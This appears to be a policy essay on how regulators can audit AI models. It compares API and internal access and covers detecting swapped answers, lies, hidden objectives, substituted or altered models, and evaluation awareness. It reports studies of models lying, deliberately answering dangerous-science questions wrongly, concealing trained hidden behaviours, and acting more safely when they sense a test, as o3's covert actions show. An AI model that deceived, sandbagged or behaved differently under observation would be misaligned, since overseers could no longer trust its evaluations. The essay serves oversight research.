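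Casper and colleagues accept that tools for interpreting models are imperfect and that nobody has worked out how to analyse a large model thoroughly. They still think a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may lead the public to trust a model more.

Cen and Alur agree that black-box tests have blind spots, so the two sides differ mainly over what access a regulator should get by default. They favor starting with queries for largely practical reasons, because a regulator can run the same black-box test on every company's model and keep using it after a developer changes the design, much as a crash test works on any car. They go too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, since elsewhere in the paper they list manipulation by developers as an unsolved problem.

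### Trading access for queries

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how far one of these resources can replace another. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network that received whatever information a regulator could obtain and produced a verdict. They trained it on examples with known correct verdicts, then tested it on new ones.

The study varied the level of access, the number of queries, and the size of the probe, which stands for the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe sees only the model's output. Next come the numerical scores behind the output, and then the model's hidden layers, which are steps in a neural network's computation, starting with the layer nearest the output. The study ran each combination 64 times with different random seeds and drew contour lines through the combinations that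 performed equally well. If a line runs from high access and few queries to low access and many queries, an auditor can substitute one for the other.

Their first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's approval rates for two groups. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With all but the smallest probes, extra queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, and larger probes cut it by 2 to 10 points. Extra access cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

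A regulator can measure the gap in approval rates between two groups through an API by counting the approvals in each. With 50 applicants from each group and approval rates near one half, the standard error of the gap is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 10 percentage points. With 5,000 from each group, it is one point. A regulator enforcing a law like New York's should therefore spend its effort on getting enough realistic applications, and has little reason to argue about access to hidden layers.

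### Answers the developer has swapped

A developer could cheat when a regulator asks a hiring tool about one applicant by returning the tool's answer for another. In their second task, Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 more small classifiers to test whether the probe could tell such substituted responses from honest ones. For each query, the developer returned the response to a similar input that got the opposite result with about the same confidence.

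They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen swapped response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

A probe given only yes-or-no outputs scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Those outputs don't identify the applicant, so the probe would have had to learn how each hidden model worked. Averaged over all numbers of queries and probe sizes, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added another 0.05, plausibly because it keeps information about the input that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

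These gains raise the average only to about 0.69, so access to the internals made cheating detectable but not obvious. The result also depends on the cheater choosing substitutes carefully. When Goyal and colleagues chose the most similar input with the opposite result and ignored its confidence, nearly all the substitutes were borderline cases, and the raw score alone was enough to detect them almost perfectly.

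A developer that can swap a model's answer can also send false internal values. In the experiment, the developer sent real values from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect faking consistent values across many layers to be harder than faking a single output, but detecting the fakes would take a sophisticated probe and many samples. A regulator that suspects such fraud would do better to run the model on machines the developer doesn't control. Running it there would still not help with evaluation awareness, where the model recognises that it is being tested.

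### Catching a model in a lie

The third task used real language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset. In each one, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is a city, and the model has been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The probe's input was the question and the reply, without the instructions.

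In these results, access and data can partly substitute for each other. The table gives average AUROC scores. The score for 100 transcripts without access to hidden layers is calculated from the gain that Goyal and colleagues report.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A regulator with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts would slightly outperform one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. It would hardly need a second layer, since each additional layer improved performance by only 0.01 or less on average. Making the probe 25 times larger improved performance by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. A regulator negotiating with a reluctant developer could therefore ask for a single layer and lose very little performance, at least for this task.

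The value of access also varied between models. Using only the reply's text, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21. Unlike on the other models, the probe kept improving on Mistral with access to deeper layers. A legal standard based on one model could easily require too much or too little access to another.

Even a detector with a score of 0.98 would not be accurate enough to establish from one reply that a model had lied, though it would be useful for choosing which transcripts people should read. Such a detector might, for example, catch 70% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, then among 100,000 replies it would flag 70 lies and about 1,000 honest answers.

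Goyal and colleagues found a larger problem when they tried the probes on kinds of lie they hadn't trained them on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes did worst when a user who said they meant harm asked a multiple-choice question about dangerous biology, chemistry or hacking, and the model chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. Scores there fell to 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance. A regulator testing whether a model can help build a weapon would particularly want to know if it was giving wrong answers on purpose.

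More data or greater access sometimes lowered the probe's scores. When the probe had access to hidden layers, extra transcripts reduced its average score on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028, apparently because it learned the details of one kind of lie too closely. On the multiple-choice lies, scores were highest when the probe used only word probabilities and fell as hidden layers were added.

The study is the best available measurement of how much an auditor gains from greater access, but it covers a narrow set of cases. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five input features and were trained on artificial data. The third task used four open-weight models on benchmark questions, and most of the lies were ones the models had been told to tell. "Full access" meant reading hidden layers, so the study did not test the value of training the model further, using gradients or seeing the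 developer's training data. The results from its probes are also only a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, since a better method might do more with the same resources.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Regulators may also worry that a model has an undisclosed objective. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. A team with the model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while the team limited to API access did not.

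This result supports the case for deeper access, but it comes from one game. It also can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, since reading the training data can be enough to reveal an objective.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison and got nearly the opposite result. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to admit to it. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the investigator, questioned each model with different sets of tools and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

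The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had the model continue pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format, using many varied openings written by a helper model. The next two best tools also needed no internal access. With one, the evaluator writes the start of the model's reply and the model finishes it. With the other, the model writes the user's next message. Without the helper's varied prompts, none of the three tools did better than chat.

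Tools that used the model's internals did worse than these. On the easiest models to audit, five such tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. One such tool, meant to make models more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an investigator may underuse a good tool, fail to pick out the useful signal, or see the evidence without drawing the right conclusion. The investigator, Haiku, is a small model, and a stronger one might get more from the internals.

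AuditBench doesn't settle the matter in favour of APIs either. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing. A developer that wanted to hide something could presumably train its model the second way. None of the tools gave the investigator the training data, so the benchmark can't rule out that access to the data decided the 2025 game.

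An ordinary commercial API may not offer these black-box tools. A developer can easily stop users from writing the start of a reply or sending text outside the chat format. A regulator with a legal right to "API access" should therefore specify that it includes these functions. They take the developer little effort to provide, and in this experiment they revealed more than access to the model's internals did.

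The model's written reasoning is just as important. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted clinical biases. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that stated the bias openly in their reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. If an API hides the reasoning, or the model doesn't state its bias there, the auditor loses much of the best evidence.

Regulators could plant flaws to find out how good their own API tests are. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a careful way to do this. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, can send any patient data to a clinical model and see the resulting score, but it cannot access the model's files or weights. The researchers add the flaw inside the tool that returns the score, so that the flawed and clean versions of a model respond in the same format.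 They keep every call and read those in which the auditor tried to look inside the tool instead of querying it. CAISI's experience with cheating models suggests that this check is sensible.

### Which questions need which access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels, which they match to the three standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice. The match is their own interpretation, and the code leaves room for others.

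Charnock and colleagues equate Access Level 1 with "best practice". It is black-box but offers far more than a customer gets. The evaluator can use a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse, see its written reasoning and switch off its safety filters. The evaluator also gets the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), details of the safeguards and at least 20 working days. Level 2, "the state of the art", adds word probabilities, further training of the model on the evaluator's own data and a description of how the developer ran its tests. Level 3, the "more innovative" standard, adds activations, gradients, the filters themselves, complete internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer Level 2 now.

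They also doubt that one kind of access can replace another. For instance, a backdoor would be very hard to find through queries, even with the full dataset. This is compatible with Goyal and colleagues' tradeoff between hidden layers and transcripts, because one resource can make up for another only when both provide evidence about the same thing. Thousands of extra transcripts can make up for part of a missing layer when detecting a familiar kind of lie, but they can't reveal a backdoor trigger that none of them contains.

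The European Commission has to match its demands to the purpose of an evaluation, so it needs to decide which question the evaluation should answer before it asks for access. The table applies the levels to questions that a regulator might have to answer in court.

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Does a chatbot on sale give more forbidden answers than its developer reports? | An ordinary API and enough prompts |
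| Does a hiring tool favour one group? | An API and realistic applications |
| Could a model help build a weapon if someone removed its safeguards? | Level 1 to test it without them, Level 2 to train it further |
| Could a skilled attacker get past the safeguards? | Level 2, or Level 3 for the strongest attacks |
| Is the developer returning the model's real answers? | Level 3, or a copy of the model that the developer doesn't control |
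| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Level 1 with flexible prompting, then training data and internals if suspicion remains |
| Did the developer know that its claim was false? | Company records and interviews with staff |

The evidence for the first two rows is strong and supports Cen and Alur's position. Evaluators have not found hidden objectives reliably enough, at any level of access, for a regulator to declare a model free of them.

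Cen and Alur's example of Facebook fits the last row. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Its data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider querying the feed might have noticed that angry posts ranked highly, but would have needed internal documents to learn about the weighting and who had approved it.

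Queries are also a poor way to investigate something that has already happened. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an outside regulator called in after an incident as the typical black-box investigator, who depends on whoever holds the model for anything beyond query access. To reconstruct events, the regulator would need the logs, the instructions in force at the time and the record of what the model did with its tools. At OpenAI, by contrast, METR had transcripts but could not query the main model. It could establish what the agents had done to Hugging Face, but could not test whether the model would do it again.

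## Whether the model tested is the model in use

A safety test protects the public only if people use the model that the regulator tested. A company can serve a different model from the one it names, or change the model after the test. The model may also behave better during testing than in ordinary use.

### Detecting a substitute model

Large models are expensive to run, so a company that sells access to one has a reason to answer some requests with a smaller model or a quantized copy. A quantized copy stores the weights less precisely to save memory and computing time. Either substitute could refuse fewer dangerous requests than the model the regulator tested.

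Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, check for this by comparing two sets of answers. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model. Because a model's wording varies by chance, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt agree, and combine the averages:

*D* = (matches between two trusted answers) + (matches between two API answers) − 2 × (matches between one of each)

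If the same model wrote all the answers, *D* should be close to zero. Suppose two trusted answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two API answers also match at 12, and a trusted answer and an API answer match at only 9. Then *D* is 12 + 12 − 18, or 6. To find out whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates *D*, and repeats this about 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

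The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% in trials on models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. In summer 2024 they ran it on 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one model as served by one company. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than $1. Some endpoints differed from Meta's published weights by more than a completely different model would have.

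A failed test doesn't prove fraud, because a faulty setting can also change a model's answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose the connection and say they gave no company the results before publication.

A dishonest company can defeat this test by using a different model for only some of the answers. When a quantized model wrote 20% of the answers in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest company. Simpler methods did no better. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style could not tell quantized copies from the originals. Asking a model its name fails because the company can instruct it to give a different one.

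Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for partial substitution. Honest companies run the same model with different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. These settings shift all the answers together, whereas partial substitution leaves most answers alone and adds a few odd ones. The test works in three steps:

1. Score each answer by how surprising it would be if the claimed model had written it.
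2. Find the temperature at which the average score is zero, which removes most of the effect of honest settings.
3. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and raise an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce. In most of the trials the limit was between five and eight answers in 200.

When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers to 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 endpoints with no substitution. Two older tests, including an adapted version of the one by Gao and colleagues, caught no substitutions under the same conditions. But in one trial the new test almost never caught the substitute, even when it wrote a quarter of the answers. That substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's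 own platform and writing long answers. This failure is worrying for regulators because an older release is an obvious substitute for a developer to use.

Auditors also need to distinguish a different model from the same model with different settings. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a test based on 80 answers flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature only 8%. It also flagged 61% of changes in how much the model reasoned before answering. A regulator might want to know about those changes too, since a model that reasons less may behave less safely even with the same weights.

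The best evidence of real substitution concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the official service is expensive or unavailable. Of 24 endpoints from three resellers, 11 failed a test that tries to identify a model from its answers. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues warn that failing the identification test is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that an endpoint that passes today could change tomorrow. The findings mean that some people who believe they are using a tested model probably aren't, but they are not evidence that developers substitute their own models.

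The method of Mei and colleagues is hard for auditors to use on closed models because it requires the claimed model's weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish. A regulator could instead save several thousand answers during its official test and compare later answers with them using the method of Gao and colleagues, which needs only text. The regulator could also require the developer to leave a copy of the model with a third party they both trust.

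### Proving which model answered

A developer could prove which model produced an answer, for example by running the model in a secure enclave, whose chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the auditor run the safety test inside such an enclave and publish the signed result in a public register. Users could then check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the one that passed. The paper's prototype used Llama 3.1.

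As with secret tests in enclaves, the slowdown is small. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4 to 8% in output speed on Nvidia's H100 chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1 to 3% on the newer B200, although standard software settings raised it to between 30 and 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, but Cai and colleagues also found a loss of less than 3% on an H100 handling many requests at once. The larger obstacle is that developers would have to adopt the system for all their customers, because regulators could not use it to check servers that don't run it.

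Cryptographic proof doesn't require trusting a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without listing them, and later proves mathematically that those weights produced a particular answer. Such proofs used to take too long. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. It proposes a method that takes milliseconds but checks only part of the computation, because it reveals only the values along a path through the network.

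*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the whole computation. For a model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 4,096 tokens, the proof cost 6.4 cents and took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. Proving the computation still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so a company could not afford to prove every answer.

A regulator wouldn't need proof of every answer. Suppose a company secretly uses a substitute model for 10% of its answers, and the regulator picks 44 answers at random and demands a proof of each. The chance that all 44 came from the right model is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. At Solberg's price, the 44 proofs would cost less than $3. The regulator must choose the answers after the company has given them, since otherwise the company could run the right model for those requests.

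Proofs have other drawbacks. Solberg's system works only with a modified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, and the company would have to serve that version to its customers. For one model, the modified and original versions agreed on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. Solberg also estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak enough information to reveal a closed model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and handles a much larger model, but by default each proof covers only one token, according to Solberg. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a successor for commercial APIs that also hides the weights, however many proofs the company issues.

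A regulator with access to the weights could use a cheaper method, which is to rerun the model on the same prompt and compare the answers. Even when the model is the same, the answers often differ, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the chip and on how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reduces the differences by having the company and the regulator use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. More than 98% of tokens then matched, and 300 tokens were enough to identify a heavily quantized model almost perfectly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) predicts the exact output on four kinds of Nvidia chip, provided the company reports its settings, so any mismatch would count as a failure.

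### Watching for changes

Even an honest company changes its models, sometimes by accident. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the faults. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, also received three unwelcome changes to its instructions that year. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

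An outsider can detect such changes cheaply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the next token. Almost any change to a model's weights shifts these probabilities slightly. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year.

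They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so most of the changes remain unconfirmed.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, tested for model changes using text alone, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a website that gives access to many companies' models, reported word probabilities. They looked for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to start its response with either of two words, because a tiny change in the weights can tip it towards one of them. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. In one case, the hosting company's public log showed that it had replaced the model with a different one.

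These methods would detect that something had changed, but not whether the model had become less safe. They could flag a new graphics chip but miss a weaker safety filter. A regulator could use them alongside a separate safety test made up of prompts that the model ought to refuse.

### How many prompts, and when to raise the alarm

Suppose a model correctly refused 98% of such prompts when the regulator tested it. The regulator wants to detect a fall to 95%, which would mean two and a half times as many forbidden answers. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. The number of prompts it needs on each date is

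*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.95)² ≈ 585

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a fall to 97% would take about 3,800 prompts, because the number needed rises very quickly as the gap shrinks.

The formula assumes that the regulator draws a new sample of prompts on each date. If the regulator reuses the same prompts, it can see which refusals have turned into answers. In the best case, where no answers have turned into refusals, about 265 prompts would be enough. But the developer may have recorded the prompts the first time the regulator used them, so the regulator should keep replacing some of them.

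At $25 per million tokens, a weekly run of 585 prompts costs about $760 a year. False alarms are a harder problem than cost. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate will produce about 2.6 false alarms a year on average, with a 93% chance of at least one. They would also tend to cluster, because an unlucky first measurement makes the model appear to have changed in every later week. The regulator should therefore use a much larger sample for the first test.

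The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the 52 tests, so that each has a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. With 585 prompts, though, the weekly chance of catching the fall to 95% would drop from 80% to about 31%. Restoring it to 80% would take about 1,280 prompts a week.

A second option is to repeat the test with new prompts after every alarm, and act only if the second test also raises an alarm. The probability of two independent false alarms in a row is 0.05 × 0.05, so this would happen about once every eight years. The chance of catching a real fall in any week would be 64%.

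A running total, which statisticians call a CUSUM chart, needs fewer prompts to detect a persistent fall in refusals. Chauvin and colleagues suggest it as an alternative to their own alarm rule. Suppose the regulator sends only 100 prompts a week. It expects about two forbidden answers if the model has not changed, and five if refusals have fallen to 95%. Each week, the regulator adds the number of forbidden answers to the total and subtracts three. It resets the total to zero if the result is negative, and raises the alarm when the total reaches six.

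For example, weeks with 2, 5, 4 and 6 forbidden answers give totals of 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the alarm goes off in the fourth week. By my calculation, this rule would give a false alarm about once in eight years and detect the fall to 95% after about four weeks on average. It uses about a sixth as many prompts as the weekly test of 585. Because it takes several weeks to detect a change, a regulator that feared a sudden, dangerous one would want the larger test as well.

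Any alarm rule has to trade false alarms against missed changes. In their study of probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when the signal was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This kept false alarms down, but they had no record of the true changes, so they could not tell how many they had missed.

### Road tests

All of this monitoring fails if the developer recognises the regulator and treats it differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and ran their pollution controls fully only during the test.

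Road tests exposed the fraud. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, reported the emissions they had measured from diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory.

Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's air regulator tested updated cars and still found too much pollution. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software.

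The cars would have kept passing laboratory tests of the same kind, however carefully the regulators ran them. The researchers succeeded because they drove the cars as customers did. The threat to withhold approval also mattered, because Volkswagen had spent more than a year explaining the measurements away.

The AI equivalent of a road test is to query the model through ordinary customer accounts. A developer that knows which account belongs to the regulator can send the regulator's prompts to a safer model or apply a stricter filter. Cai and colleagues describe a subtler method, in which the developer recognises well-known test questions and runs the advertised model only for those. The regulator should therefore spread its queries over several accounts and use prompts that resemble those of real customers. This would also make it harder for a developer to swap individual answers, as in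 the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, because it would not know which ones to swap.

A regulator could also send the same prompts through its official account and through customer accounts, then compare the results. It wouldn't need the model's weights or a trusted copy of the model. If the model correctly refused 98% of prompts sent through the official account and 95% of those sent through customer accounts, about 585 prompts for each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The developer would then have to explain it.

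Regulators may have trouble testing a model through secret accounts. Developers suspend customers who keep asking for help with weapons, and some ask customers to prove who they are. Developers' terms may also forbid testing through secret accounts. A law that gives a regulator the power to test should therefore explicitly allow it to test unannounced and under another name. Ordinary accounts also give less access than official ones, so a regulator needs both kinds.

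### When the model notices the test

Even if the regulator hides its identity from the developer, a model with evaluation awareness may recognise an odd or overly tidy scenario as a test and behave better as a result. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests, but a model can have this ability without anyone programming it, and the developer may not want it.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, reports an experiment that measured how OpenAI's o3 behaves differently when it reasons that it might be in a test. The tests looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When the researchers deleted the passages containing this reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages into other reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

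This is strong evidence because the researchers changed the model's belief and observed the result, rather than only finding a correlation. For o3 in these scenarios, an ordinary test could have missed nearly half of the misbehaviour. The effect may be much larger or smaller for other models, and for simpler tests such as whether a model refuses to give bomb-making instructions.

Reading a model's written reasoning catches only some of the cases in which it recognizes a test. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found unwritten signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in the written reasoning. Another Anthropic method found signs in 16% of cases where the model had written nothing about being tested. Later in 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated, and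 the UK's AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box test. It wants them to have the model's raw reasoning and internal activations, versions with weaker safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. If a developer's own staff can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour.

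The case for access to reasoning and activations seems sound to me, at least for tests of deception, where a customer account gives an evaluator little useful information. But "always" overstates the evidence, and Apollo Research would itself benefit from wider access. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested may disturb it in other ways, so some of the extra misbehaviour could be a side effect. A regulator could check this by suppressing something unrelated to testing and seeing whether misbehaviour rises as much.

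More realistic tests would also help. With suitable privacy protections, a regulator could rerun real conversations that a developer had recorded, up to the point where the model had to make a difficult choice. Those prompts would contain fewer of the signs that reveal an invented scenario. This is harder for an AI agent, because the regulator would also have to reproduce the websites, files and programs the agent was using.

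### What monitoring through an API cannot see

A developer's most capable model may have no public API. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model, and querying OpenAI's products would not have revealed what it was doing. For such models, a regulator needs reports from the developer, evaluators on site, or a legal right of access.

The regulator also can't test customers' private versions, because its account only gives access to the standard product. A bank might train a model further on its own documents, give it access to its customers' accounts and run it on private servers. Another business might write instructions that make the model less cautious. These versions could behave quite differently from the standard product. Somebody would have to test each important use separately, or require the business to keep records.

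Monitoring also doesn't measure harm, because it records how a model answers the regulator's prompts, not what people ask or what they do with the answers. If a model gives forbidden answers to 2% of risky requests and the number of those requests grows from 10,000 to 100,000 a day, forbidden answers will rise from 200 to 2,000 a day, but the regulator's weekly figure will still be 2%. The regulator would need usage data from the developer to notice the increase, and reports from hospitals, police and the victims of cyberattacks to learn whether anyone was hurt.

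## Whether regulators can replicate developers' evidence

A regulator may get a different result from the developer's even when both are honest and the regulator is sure it is querying the right model. Rerunning 1,000 prompts is easy, but developers also rely on evidence that is harder to replicate, including tests that take weeks or depend on particular people, and claims about how the company behaves.

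### What each kind of evidence costs to repeat

Automated benchmarks are the cheapest to replicate. At $25 per million tokens, 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each cost $25. Even if the developer allows only 20 requests a minute, the regulator can finish within an hour.

Agent tests cost more because the model works through many steps, using tools such as a web browser. If each of 500 tasks uses a million tokens at the same price, one run costs $12,500, and five runs to average out random variation cost $62,500. Most regulators could afford that, but time is a tighter limit than money. With 200 steps per task and the same limit of 20 requests a minute, the five runs would take more than two weeks.

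Red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, is harder to repeat because the result depends on the experts. Brundage and colleagues note that the worst behaviour a team finds is a lower bound on the worst the model can do. If each of five experts has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, the team will miss it about one time in six, even if an equally skilled team has already found it. A regulator whose experts find nothing has learned fairly little. But a successful attack is easy to replay once somebody has written it down, and one is enough to refute a claim that no such attack exists.

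Repeating a trial with human subjects can take months, and a regulator cannot replicate evidence about a developer's past conduct at all. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights one example from the company's 186-page report. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, which it had not noticed earlier. Once the company had closed the gap, a new test of the model would have found nothing wrong, so somebody would have had to check the records of what the filters had covered and when.

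### A trial with 153 novices

Developers worry that a chatbot could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Benchmarks can measure what a model knows about virology, but not whether a person with no laboratory skills could use that knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

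The participants worked without guidance on five tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous organisms. They attended an average of 37 sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay alone would be about $450,000.

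Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, so the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference at the much lower rates they found.

An exact repeat of the trial would settle little because the groups would be too small. If the true success rate among people using the models were 5.2%, a second group of 77 would usually have one to eight successes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a regulator would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as in the original trial.

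The models would also have changed. Even during the trial, participants gained access to new ones: GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end. The paper appeared six months later. A regulator that repeated the trial with current models would be testing something different, and it could repeat the trial with the old models only if the developers kept them running. It would also need the developers to switch off the safety classifiers, which were off in the original trial.

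Developers also have trouble finding time for such studies. According to Mahajan, who criticised the Claude Opus 5 system card on a forum, Anthropic skipped them for that model because it did not have time.

Re-analysing a study's data is quicker than repeating the study and could reveal more. On the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of participants with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues report both results, but a company that wanted to reassure the public could report only the first. A regulator with the raw data could calculate both itself.

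It could also check the researchers' decisions. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original, because the materials they had supplied made the original target impractical. A statistician could recompute the result with the old threshold in minutes. In a further analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have lowered people's chances of success or more than doubled them, so a developer could not honestly cite the trial as proof that its model gave no help.

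### Why honest reruns disagree

Chance affects results more in agent tests than in tests with simple prompts because agent tests usually have fewer tasks. If a model has a 40% chance of completing each of 50 tasks, the standard error of its score is 6.9 percentage points. Two runs of the same test could then differ by 19 points by chance alone.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent try, a developer that allows five tries and counts any success will report a success rate of about 67%, while a regulator that allows one try will find 20%. A token limit has a similar effect, because a model that runs out of tokens partway through a task scores the same as one that could never have done it. Different tools or instructions can also change what an agent can do, and a stricter grader can fail work that the developer's grader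 passed.

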